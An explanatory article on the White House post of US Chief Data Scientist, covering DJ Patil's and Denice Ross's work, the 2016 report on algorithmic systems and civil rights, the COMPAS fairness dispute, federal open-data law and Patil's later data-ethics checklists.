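# DJ Patil and Denice Ross as US Chief Data Scientists at the White House

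## What the US Chief Data Scientist does and who has held the post

The US Chief Data Scientist works in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and advises on how the federal government collects, uses and shares data. Barack Obama's administration created the post in February 2015 and gave it to DJ Patil, an applied mathematician who had worked at LinkedIn, PayPal and other technology companies. Denice Ross, a former data official for the city of New Orleans, became the second Chief Data Scientist in November 2021 under Joe Biden. Her deputy, Dominique Duval-Diop, succeeded her in May 2023.

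The post bears on AI policy because agencies need detailed data to check whether their algorithmic systems treat groups differently. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people or cases, together with the data and people around it. An agency cannot check whether such a system treats rural applicants worse than urban ones, for example, unless its data distinguish the two. Patil worked on a 2016 White House report on algorithmic systems and civil rights, and Ross pressed agencies for disaggregated data, which show each group or place separately. Under Biden, the White House placed the US Chief Data Scientist in the same OSTP team as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinated federal work on AI.

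### An adviser's powers

Congress founded OSTP in 1976, after Richard Nixon abolished the previous White House science staff. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a briefing for members of Congress, lists the posts the law provides for: a director, a chief technology officer (CTO) and up to four associate directors, all subject to Senate confirmation. Each president decides how to organize the rest of the office. Donald Trump's first administration organized OSTP into three divisions and Biden's into six teams, with the US Chief Data Scientist on the CTO's team. The title is therefore not established by statute, and a president can end it by appointing nobody.

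OSTP's staff brief the people around the president, chair the interagency groups where departments decide who does what, draft and publish policy frameworks, and recruit. Blevins gives the example of the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which offered five principles for designing and using automated systems. Such frameworks don't regulate companies or compel agencies to act.

OSTP's limits are clearest in budgeting. Each year it writes a memo on research priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget and issues instructions to agencies. OSTP then comments while agencies negotiate with OMB, but the president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices. OSTP also has no large programme fund of its own, and Congress gave it $7.96 million in total for 2023.

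That sum covers few salaries. Biden's 2023 budget asked for 46 full-time positions, yet OSTP's staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. Blevins explains that the office relies heavily on civil servants on loan from other agencies, people from universities and state governments, and fellows often paid by outside organizations. A chief data scientist can therefore recruit staff without a budget for them, though fellows generally stay for a year and everyone on loan has another employer to return to. FedScoop reported that by September 2022 Ross had spent ten months building a small team.

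### The open data order and Patil's memo

The White House already had a data policy when Patil joined. *Executive Order 13642*, issued on 9 May 2013, made open and machine-readable publication the default for new and modernised government information. Open data, in this sense, are government data that anyone may use and that a computer can process directly, such as a structured file rather than a scanned page of figures. Obama justified the order by pointing to weather data and the Global Positioning System, which the government had released decades earlier and which companies had since used for navigation systems, storm warnings and precision farming.

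In the order, Obama told the director of OMB to issue an Open Data Policy in consultation with the CTO and two other officials, and told agencies to meet its deadlines. The CTO and the government's chief information officer then had 30 days to publish a repository of tools and good practice. Agencies had to examine risks to privacy, confidentiality and security at each stage of handling information, withhold anything whose release would endanger them, and report progress every quarter. The order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, which is usual for such orders, and Obama could only request that independent agencies comply. The president and OMB therefore held the authority over agencies, while the CTO's team consulted and supplied tools. Patil joined that team, with the full title of Deputy CTO for Data Policy and Chief Data Scientist.

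Patil (2015), in *Unleashing the Power of Data to Serve the American People*, a public memo of 20 February, described four activities. He would set out a vision for how federal data could yield the greatest social return. He would create nationwide data policies that let agencies share services and adopt newer practices. He would work with agencies on managing data well and maintaining databases over the long term. He would also recruit data scientists into public service, where they could connect government with universities and industry. A data policy that bound agencies needed the backing of OMB or the president. Of the four activities, recruitment depended least on anyone else's authority.

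The memo also named three priority areas. One was precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes, environment and way of life. Another was "responsible data science", by which Patil meant policy that protects privacy and weighs social and ethical consequences. The third was usable data products, where Patil made the memo's main argument, that open data are "necessary, but not always sufficient" to create value. He gave the example of an MRI file, whose zeros and ones are of little use to a patient until a computer turns them into a picture. Similarly, an agency could obey the 2013 order in full, post thousands of files, and help almost nobody except a few specialists. Patil wanted the government to go further and build products that combine several sources and present the result in a form people can use.

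This gave the government part of the work of turning raw data into something useful, which Obama's order had left largely to entrepreneurs. In an interview soon after his appointment, Scientific American's *First White House Data Chief Discusses His Top Priorities*, Patil described what such a product might do in a disaster. A local department could map fuel sites, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency could lay that map over data on weather and flood plains. He also cited the National Weather Service, which produced 21 terabytes of data a day and made a subset of it as easy to reach as a phone app.

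Patil's priorities in the interview differed slightly from those in the memo. Precision medicine was still first. Obama's 2016 budget had $215 million for it, and Patil had a role in working out how patients, researchers and hospitals could share records without giving up privacy. Opening up more data came second, and placing more data specialists inside agencies came third. He treated responsible use as a condition on all of the work. His test was whether people who contribute their data to a medical programme know what researchers do with it and what withdrawing would mean.

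In 2023, a summary of Ross's duties by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, listed a vision for the social return on federal data, good practice in agencies, and the recruitment of data scientists. These were similar to three of Patil's four activities, with only the nationwide policies missing. Ross has said that the role's focus can change with the leadership, according to FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026), and she described her own job as building agencies' capacity to disaggregate data so that they could find communities that programmes had left behind and act on what they found.

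### The holders and the gaps between them

As a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Patil used open weather data from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to improve numerical forecasting. He later worked at the Defense Department on social network analysis as a way to anticipate threats. He also worked in the private sector, including at LinkedIn, Skype, PayPal, eBay and the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, according to Federal News Network's *White House hires DJ Patil, jumps into the chief data officer pool*.

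Ross had used federal data at the local level before she joined the federal government. She co-directed a non-profit called the Data Center and then became Director of Enterprise Information for the City of New Orleans, according to her biography at the National Conference on Citizenship. In 2014 she joined the federal government as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a temporary post for outside specialists, and co-founded the White House Police Data Initiative, according to *Denice Ross*, a profile by the think tank ITIF.

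| Period | Holder | President |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to January 2017 | DJ Patil | Obama |
| January 2017 to November 2021 | Nobody | Trump, then Biden |
| November 2021 to May 2023 | Denice Ross | Biden |
| 16 May 2023 to 2024 | Dominique Duval-Diop | Biden |
| Rest of 2024 | Unclear, possibly Ross | Biden |
| 2025 to late 2026 | Nobody known | Trump |

The first gap lasted nearly five years, including Biden's first ten months. MeriTalk counts Duval-Diop as the third holder ever, which implies that no one held the post between Patil and Ross. Trump's first administration did fill other posts on the CTO's team, with Michael Kratsios as CTO and Lynne Parker as a deputy. But OSTP was small in those years. Its own full-time staff fell to 19 in 2018, the lowest number in Blevins's series, which starts in 1993.

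In May 2023, Ross rose to Deputy CTO for Tech Capacity, and Duval-Diop, who had been deputy chief data scientist for a year, succeeded her as US Chief Data Scientist. OSTP (2023) listed both women on its staff that October, with Duval-Diop now also a deputy CTO. Duval-Diop left in 2024 to become deputy chief data officer at the Commerce Department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names Dominique Duval-Diop as Deputy Chief Data Officer*.

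It is unclear whether Ross then took the title back. Her biography at the Federation of American Scientists, where she now works, lists deputy CTO and chief data scientist as her most recent posts, without dates. In The PolicyViz Podcast's *The Future of America's Data* (2026), the host said that Ross had left the position of US chief data scientist at the end of 2024, and she did not correct this. She may have held the post a second time, or both sources may have used chief data scientist as shorthand because it is the better-known title. Either way, the host's date is a reasonable guide to when she left the White House.

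The post appears to be vacant in 2026. Axios (2025) listed Trump's choices for science and technology posts that January, among them Kratsios as OSTP director, Parker to run the president's council of science advisers, and Sriram Krishnan as senior policy adviser for AI. The list included nobody for a data post. It is weak evidence on its own because it came so early, but no later appointment has come to light, and FedScoop's October 2026 profile of Ross describes the role without naming a current holder.

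### Agency chief data officers and the 2019 law

While the White House post was vacant, Congress required federal agencies to appoint chief data officers, who each manage a single agency's data. A few agencies, including the Department of Transportation and the Federal Communications Commission, had already done so voluntarily by early 2015. The requirement came in the OPEN Government Data Act, which Trump signed in January 2019 as part of a wider law on evidence in policymaking. The act also set up a council where the officers could coordinate. Ross told the PolicyViz host that when she returned to government in 2021, she was struck by how much more capacity agencies had, with chief data officers in most of the major ones and hiring pools for data scientists.

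The act also turned much of the 2013 policy into law. Agencies must inventory their data, publish what they can in open formats and write open data plans. The inventories are the harder part, because agencies must now also list the data they withhold and explain why. Earlier rules covered only data fit for publication.

Carrying this out has taken far longer than Congress intended. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives July 2019 as the deadline for OMB to tell agencies how to build the inventories. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) records that OMB did so on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The officers' council had lapsed in December 2024, and OMB revived it the day it issued the guidance, according to FedScoop.

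The guidance stayed in effect after the change of president. It gave agencies until 30 September 2026 to publish full inventories under a new common format for describing datasets. The council released a 78-page manual only a month before that date, and its chair, Kirsten Dalboe, did not expect everyone to finish. In FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026), she recommended a phased approach and said that the cataloguing would probably never be complete. She also said that an agency can hardly prepare its data for AI tools if it does not know what data it holds or what they are fit for. In the same article, Taka Ariga of the Data Foundation, a data policy non-profit, gave the example of "CDC", which in government files may mean the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a calculated date of confinement. A chatbot needs a good description of the dataset to tell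 which.

Four weeks after the deadline, much of the groundwork was still missing. In *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, Ma (2026) and three colleagues at the Data Foundation checked 24 large agencies against five requirements of the wider evidence law, such as a current open data plan and a full set of designated officials. No agency met all five, and only six had a current open data plan. Twelve of the agencies' 72 positions for chief data officers, evaluation officers and statistical officials were vacant. These figures count documents and appointments, so an agency with an expired plan may still publish good data. The vacancies are harder to excuse because the law requires agencies to fill those positions, and the chief data officers would have to finish the inventories.

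## Patil in office, 2015 to 2017: justice data and the report on algorithms and civil rights

Patil made responsible data science one of three priorities in his 2015 memo. In May 2016 he followed it with *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, which he wrote with Megan Smith, the CTO, and Cecilia Muñoz, director of the White House Domestic Policy Council. White House staff meanwhile ran two programmes on justice data, one with police departments and one with local governments that wanted to keep people with mental illness out of jail.

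The White House had encountered the issue of data and civil rights before Patil arrived. Early in 2014 Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to review how government and business used large datasets. Podesta set out to assess privacy law, but civil rights leaders raised concerns about discrimination, as Sullivan (2014) reported in *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans*. They described how an employer could map where applicants live and mark down those far from work. They had no specific cases to offer, which was also a difficulty for the 2016 report.

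### Two sources of unfairness

Smith, Patil and Muñoz argued that basing a decision on data does not make it objective. They traced unfairness to the data fed into a system and to the system's design. The Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* lists incomplete, outdated and unrepresentative records as data problems, whose errors carry over into the results.

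A system's design can cause unfairness even when every record is correct. GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination* retells one of the report's examples, in which a startup wants to hire people who took an early interest in computing. If boys in some communities get to use computers at a younger age than girls, the software will favour men. The report also raises concerns about systems that are too opaque for anyone to challenge or that treat a correlation as a cause.

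The commuting example from 2014 appeared again. According to Nextgov's *White House: If Unchecked, Big Data Could Lead to Discrimination* (2016), software may learn that employees who live near work tend to stay longer and then give lower ratings to everyone who lives farther away, which could favour some racial or economic groups.

Suppose a hiring screen rejects applicants with long commutes. It passes 70 of 100 applicants from one racial group and 40 of 100 from another, so the second group passes at 57% of the first group's rate. If the city is segregated and the second group lives mostly on the outskirts, commuting distance carries much of the same information as race. It is then a proxy, a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected trait. The employer can't fix this by deleting race from the screen, because race was never entered into the software. Calculating the two pass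 rates also requires a separate record of applicants' race.

### Four case studies and a call for audits

The report applied this analysis to credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. For each, it described a problem, how data might help solve it, and what could go wrong.

Many Americans have too little credit history for a lender to score. A lender could look at phone bills, education or social media instead, and so lend to people it would otherwise turn away. But it might also judge applicants by their contacts, who may have little credit history either. Applicants would struggle to correct an error in a score drawn from so many sources. Employers could use software to find qualified people from underrepresented groups, but a badly chosen goal, such as a short commute, could lead the software to screen out those same people.

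The report discussed universities that predict which students will graduate. Family income is a strong predictor, because poorer students more often drop out for lack of money. A university that used the prediction in admissions would reject applicants for their parents' income rather than their ability. The report also criticized the government's own College Scorecard, a website for comparing colleges. Federal data lacked details of each student's preparation, which limited how well the site could match students to colleges.

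The criminal justice study covered tools that warn a police department when an officer seems likely to use excessive force. It also covered the danger that new technology would lead police to treat people unequally.

*Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights* set out "equal opportunity by design" as its general principle, which means considering fairness from the start and throughout a product's life instead of waiting for complaints. It recommended research on algorithmic discrimination, a more diverse technical workforce, training across disciplines, and standards for government and business. It also recommended letting people correct their data and appeal decisions.

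The recommendation that drew the most attention was to promote "algorithmic auditing and external testing" of big data systems. An auditor of the hypothetical commuting screen could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the home address to see whether distance drives the rejections, and could ask for pass rates by race to see which groups are rejected most often. Neither test requires access to the code, and only the second requires the employer's help.

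The report was not binding. According to the post announcing it, which The Living Library's *Big Risks, Big Opportunities* reproduces at length, the report was meant to prompt conversation, research and action, not to offer remedies. Fisher Phillips' *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016), a note from a law firm that represents employers, called the report too vague to reveal any enforcement policy or even which institution would act. That was fair, since OSTP had no power to order an audit.

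Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was about to publish a book on harmful algorithms, was more enthusiastic. In *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, she called the report remarkable and said that auditing was what she wanted to do with her life. She complained that the report contained warnings about potential problems but few examples of problems that had already occurred.

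Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of data, made nearly the same observation in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data* but drew the opposite conclusion. He welcomed the report as more optimistic than Podesta's and cited Patil's appointment as one likely reason. But he wrote that every harm in the case studies was hypothetical while several of the benefits were real, and that giving the two equal weight would make people fear data without cause.

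### The COMPAS dispute

Later that month the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an audit of COMPAS, a commercial product already in use that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to the article, its maker, Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions. None asked about race, but some asked whether a parent had ever gone to prison and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race (known as proxies), such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out lowers accuracy.

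ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth and looked for new arrests within two years. Their main comparison included 7,214 people with enough follow-up, and they counted a medium or high score as "higher risk".

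| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label among people with no new arrest (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among people with a new arrest (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among people with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe relied on the bottom row, which shows that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either group, so a judge could read it the same way for both. *Response to ProPublica*, which Northpointe published under its later name, equivant, maintains that the scores are equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

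*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a September 2016 paper by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reanalysed the data and also found no racial bias. Among people with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. The score ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups.

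Both sides had counted correctly. The measures conflict because the groups had different rates of new arrests. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* the share of higher-risk labels that a new arrest follows, and *m* the share of people with a new arrest whom the score missed. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

This follows from the definitions. The score correctly labels a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group as higher risk. Multiplying that share by (1 − *v*)/*v* gives the share it wrongly labels higher risk, and dividing by 1 − *p* expresses the result as a share of everyone with no new arrest. Even if the score were equally good for both groups, with *v* at 60% and *m* at 40%, the arrest rates in the table would produce a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Unequal arrest rates could therefore account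 for much of the gap ProPublica found.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in 2016, as Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) recount in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*. When two groups have different rates of reoffending, an imperfect classifier can't have both equal error rates and labels that mean the same for each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for scores that give a probability. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool can partly avoid this conflict by giving scores that mean the same for both groups alongside yes-or-no recommendations with equal error rates, and applies the method to COMPAS. By the formula above, though, a positive recommendation would then be right more often for one group than the other.

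Flores and his co-authors also pointed out that Northpointe had designed the scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But Broward County did use it before trial, so this is a criticism of the county at least as much as of ProPublica. Another objection was that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When Flores and his co-authors counted only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Fewer people were wrongly labeled higher risk, but the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about two to nearly three.

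Later researchers found problems with both ProPublica's data and Northpointe's claim that a score means the same for everyone. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that inflated the number of reoffenders in the two-year dataset by over 40%, raising the overall rate of new offences from about 36% to 45%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Han and colleagues tested Northpointe's claim and found that it held at first, but after about nine months a racial gap appeared among people with low scores. They suggest that differences in housing, work and social support may explain the gap.

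All of these tests count arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will reproduce that difference. The White House had this kind of problem in mind when it named data as a source of unfairness in its report. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the racial bias against Black defendants in the COMPAS data at 12% to 19%, depending on the method. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on its controls, and court records leave out much that matters about a person's life.

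New was wrong to treat the concerns as hypothetical, though he may have been right about the contents of the report. ProPublica described a Wisconsin judge who saw Paul Zilly's high COMPAS scores, threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, the sentence he said he would probably have given if he had never seen the scores. The case shows that a score could change a sentence, though it doesn't show racial bias.

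Examples of bias were scarce partly because few people had looked for them. The researcher Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk tools, told PropPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on whether such scores were racially biased. But a large 2016 study tested a federal tool and found no bias, which gives New's optimism some support.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in the audit recommendation that O'Neil had welcomed. The recommendation called for further study of transparency and accountability, but it didn't specify which errors an auditor should try to equalize. Auditors can agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about whether COMPAS is fair.

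### From the report to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The report's influence is easier to see in later documents than in agencies' practice. In the autumn of 2016, the White House published a report on AI that built on its three earlier reports on big data. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) quotes the audit recommendation in discussing how to assess algorithms. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Addressing Challenges at the Intersection of Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) still found that the White House and federal agencies lacked the capacity to address civil rights problems in technology. It noted that agencies enforcing equal opportunity law were short of technical expertise, a gap the White House had identified in 2014.

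OSTP returned to the subject in October 2022 with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Under one of its five principles, set out in the White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, designers should assess a system's effects on different groups, use representative data and guard against proxies. This is more specific than "equal opportunity by design", but it addresses the same two sources of unfairness. The resemblance doesn't prove that the 2016 report led to the Blueprint, since many researchers had worked on algorithmic fairness in between.

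The Blueprint's text is now on the archived website of the Biden White House. Because it was not binding, the Trump administration could disregard it without repealing anything.

### The Police Data Initiative

In 2015, Obama announced the Police Data Initiative, which Ross co-founded. Participating departments agreed to publish data on matters such as stops and the use of force. Some also worked with researchers on early-warning systems meant to identify officers who need training or counselling before they harm someone.

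Many departments already had such systems, but they were crude. A typical one alerted a supervisor when an officer reached a set number of complaints in a given period. Scientific American's *Can Police Use Data Science to Prevent Deadly Encounters?* explains that these systems used one source of data at a time. They did not account for an officer's experience, whether the officer had responded alone, or where and when the incident took place. They treated two officers with three complaints each the same, even if one worked quiet day shifts and the other worked nights in the most violent part of the city.

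Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, and Nashville, Tennessee, worked with the University of Chicago on a replacement, according to *Data science confronts law enforcement*. The researchers combined the departments' databases and used machine learning to identify officers and calls with a higher risk of excessive force, an upheld complaint or an injury to the officer. Data Science for Social Good's *Early Intervention System for Adverse Police Interactions* describes the Charlotte project, in which four fellows and a mentor worked with the local department and the White House.

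The method is much like that of COMPAS, but it scores police officers instead of defendants. It can mislabel officers too, and complaints, like arrests, depend partly on who reports them. But a wrong label does less harm if it leads to extra training instead of a longer stay in jail.

### The Data-Driven Justice Initiative

In June 2016 the White House launched the Data-Driven Justice Initiative with 67 city, county and state governments. Its staff had noticed that a small number of people repeatedly pass through jails, emergency rooms and shelters. The White House's *Call to Action* gives the example of Miami-Dade County, Florida, where 97 people with serious mental illness spent more than 39,000 days in jails, hospitals and psychiatric facilities over four years. Their services cost $13.7 million. The average was about 400 days and $141,000 per person.

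Such people are hard to find because each institution keeps its own records. The jail may know that a man has come in ten times, and the hospital that he has visited its emergency room twenty times, but neither has the full picture. A county that joined the initiative would:

1. collect records of emergency calls, arrests, jail bookings, hospital admissions and mental health care;
2. link the records that belong to the same person;
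3. rank people by how often they come into contact with these services;
4. connect those at the top of the list with treatment, housing or other help.

The White House worked with Amazon Web Services and other companies on a shared platform that would combine and anonymize the records. Anonymous data are enough for counting frequent users, but a caseworker needs names to help them, so someone has to keep a key that links the records to names. Matching records also produces errors. When ProPublica linked COMPAS scores to court records by name and birth date, a check of 400 cases found mistakes in almost 4%. A similar mistake in a county's system could put one person's arrest in another person's health file.

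Counties also promised to equip police to take people in a mental health crisis to treatment instead of arresting them. Miami-Dade had already trained its officers to do this. Over five years they answered nearly 50,000 such calls and made only 109 arrests. The jail population fell from over 7,000 to about 4,700, and the county closed a jail. These results explain why the White House thought the approach would work, but they predate the initiative, so the initiative didn't produce them. The figures also aren't compared with another county's, and other changes may have helped reduce the jail population.

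The counties' third promise was to work towards using risk scores to decide which defendants to release before trial. Within weeks of ProPublica's investigation, the White House was therefore encouraging local governments to adopt such tools, although it asked for "validated" ones. Its evidence came from Charlotte-Mecklenburg, where the jail population had fallen by 40%, with no rise in reported crime, since the county introduced a pretrial tool in 2014. That tool was separate from the early-warning project for police officers. Again there was no comparison group, and the White House did not break down the tool's errors by race, the central issue in the COMPAS dispute.

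By January 2017 the initiative had grown to 140 jurisdictions with more than 94 million residents. On 23 January, three days after Trump took office, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Arnold Foundation to Continue Data-Driven Criminal Justice Effort Launched Under Obama Administration* (2017) announced that two of the staff who had helped launch it, Lynn Overmann and Kelly Jin, would continue the work at the foundation. Jin had advised both the CTO and the Chief Data Scientist, and the foundation had already paid for Overmann's White House fellowship.

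The foundation had a stake in the subject. It had developed the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool that several states used, and it also helped fund ProPublica. It announced that participating communities reported better outcomes and lower costs, but it gave no figures for the initiative as a whole. The number of jurisdictions includes every government that signed up, whether or not it linked its records or kept anyone out of jail.

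### Precision medicine

Patil also worked on precision medicine, the first priority in his memo. The National Institutes of Health ran the main research programme, later named All of Us, which aimed to collect health data from at least a million volunteers. Patil's task was to make medical records easier to share safely. Data-Driven Justice involved a similar technical problem, but its counties were linking records that their jails and hospitals already held rather than data from people who had agreed to take part.

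## Patil after office, 2017 to 2026: data ethics and his views on AI

A year after leaving the White House, Patil called on data scientists to write a code of ethics. In a post quoted in Global Nerdy's *Data science reading list for Wednesday, October 31, 2018* (2018), he compared the code to doctors' Hippocratic oath and asked the whole field to agree on its principles together. On 6 February 2018 he opened a meeting in San Francisco where dozens of data scientists from companies, governments and non-profits started on a draft. In WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?* he said that people who work in technology need the power to object when they see something wrong.

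Critics responded quickly. Eubanks (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, complained that the drafters had left out the people whom automated decisions affect. The data scientist Schaun Wheeler replied to Patil in HackerNoon's *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics* that a code is only words unless someone can punish those who ignore it, and he doubted that any group of data scientists was cohesive enough to do so. He later added that a code everyone would adopt willingly is unnecessary, and that any other code is a way to coerce people who disagree. But this overlooks data scientists who want to behave well and don't know what to check, for whom Patil designed his next project.

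### Checklists instead of oaths

In *Ethics and Data Science*, Loukides, Mason and Patil (2018) argued that the field already had good principles and that the difficulty was applying them. Mike Loukides was Patil's editor at the technology publisher O'Reilly, and Hilary Mason had written an earlier book with Patil. The new book was free and 39 pages long. In a post announcing it, *Ethics + Data Science*, Patil (2018) called the book a "0.1 release", as if it were unfinished software, and asked readers to report what worked.

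By then Patil had become less enthusiastic about oaths. In *Of oaths and checklists*, published by O'Reilly, he and his co-authors gave four objections. People take an oath once and can then forget it. Its wording is too general to act on. For example, a promise to do no harm was little use to patients when doctors didn't know to wash their hands. People who are behaving badly can also take an oath and feel reassured that they are ethical. And people who promise to obtain informed consent don't learn from the promise how to obtain it from millions of internet users.

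Patil also pointed out in an interview, *Is there a data science code of ethics?*, that doctors take an oath but the administrators who might sell their patients' data do not. The academic paper *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* similarly argues that an oath would mostly penalize workers while companies kept profiting from the data. A checklist has the same weakness if only the data scientists use it.

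Loukides, Mason and Patil took their alternative, a checklist, from the surgeon Atul Gawande's 2009 book *The Checklist Manifesto*. Surgeons know not to leave a sponge inside a patient, but under pressure they sometimes do. A short list that the team completes at every operation makes such mistakes rarer. The three wanted developers to go through a similar list at the start of a project and again before each release. They kept the questions short because a British government workbook had 46 open-ended ones, and they expected busy developers to fill it in without much thought.

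They saw some value in codes, because writing one gets people talking about the subject. In an April 2019 interview with Kampfe in *On Data Ethics*, Patil called codes and oaths necessary but not sufficient.

### The five Cs

The book also contains five principles for data products. Patil told Kampfe that the three began with the Nuremberg Code, which made consent a condition of medical experiments after the Nazi atrocities. They asked what the code would have needed if the Nazis had had modern databases, and concluded that consent was not enough. O'Reilly's *The five Cs* explains the principles they arrived at:

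- Consent: people agree to what a company collects and how it will use it. Most such agreements are all or nothing, like the form a patient must sign on entering hospital.
- Clarity: people understand what they are agreeing to. The ticketing site Eventbrite had a clause that let it film its customers' events, and dropped it after customers noticed and complained.
- Consistency: a company keeps to its terms over time. Facebook failed to enforce its own when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used its data.
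- Control and transparency: people can see what happens to their data, and can change or delete them.
- Consequences and harm: a company thinks through what its data could do to a person or a group. In 2006 AOL released anonymized search records, and outsiders were able to identify some of the users.

Loukides soon had doubts about the first of these, consent. In *Rethinking informed consent*, Loukides (2019) wrote that consent is at best the beginning of ethical data use, and perhaps not a very good one.

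### The checklist applied to Strava's map

The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' activity so that people could find new places to run or cycle. In 2018 people noticed that the map also showed military bases and patrol routes in Iraq and Afghanistan, because American soldiers had worn fitness trackers there. Loukides, Mason and Patil used the map as an example of unforeseen consequences, but they didn't apply their own checklist to it. The table applies the checklist to the map, with related questions combined.

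| Checklist questions | Applied to Strava's map |
|---|---|
| Have we listed how people could attack or abuse it? | A cluster of tracks in an otherwise empty area can give away a base. |
| Are the data fair and representative, and do we understand their biases? | The map shows where the app's users exercise. In a war zone, most of them may be foreign soldiers. |
| Does the team have varied backgrounds and opinions? | A colleague who had served overseas might have noticed the danger. |
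| What consent do we need, how do we collect it, and have we explained it? | Agreeing to record a run is different from agreeing to appear on a public map, even without a name. |
| Can people get redress for harm? | Strava could delete a track, but nobody could make a base's location secret again. |
| Can we shut it down? | Yes, though copies would remain. |
| Is it fair to different groups, with similar error rates? | The map predicts nothing about anyone, so it has no error rates. But it endangers soldiers far more than city joggers. |
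| Do we keep checking it over time? | A harmless area becomes sensitive when troops arrive. |
| Do we have a plan to protect users' data? | Security against hackers wouldn't have helped, because Strava published the map itself. |

The question about abuse was the most likely to have prevented the exposure, but a team could list burglars and stalkers, tick the box and never think of soldiers. Loukides, Mason and Patil concede that an analysis can be inadequate, but say that a team that ticks the box has at least gone on record. The consent questions would have helped less, because a base appears on the map when many soldiers run there, and one soldier refusing consent doesn't hide it.

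### Evidence on codes and checklists

The best test of a code of ethics came out four months after the book. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to respond to 11 dilemmas, most based on real questions developers had posted online. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version.

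The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and lowered pollution only during those tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

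The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On a dilemma about collecting users' data, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first option, against 44% of those who didn't, but the group was too small for that gap to be statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study measured what the ACM's text added to a general appeal. It also relied on participants' reports of what they would do. Still, the result supports the book's claim that reading a code once changes little. Several earlier studies in other professions found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, while others found no effect.

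Real cases may work better. None of the 19 students who recognized Dieselgate would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. But the result gives some support to another part of *Ethics and Data Science*, a set of case studies from Princeton for teams to discuss.

No comparable experiment has tested the 13-question checklist. The closest study is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020), which cites the checklist as a prominent example. The researchers held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops with a total of 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In the workshops, participants marked up a draft fairness checklist and discussed how their teams would use it.

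Participants reported that fairness work depended on individuals who happened to care about it and risked their careers by slowing everyone down. One described being the "annoying squeaky wheel". Most liked the idea of a checklist, because a formal step would let them raise a problem without looking like troublemakers. Several feared that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking. One recalled colleagues who completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was secure.

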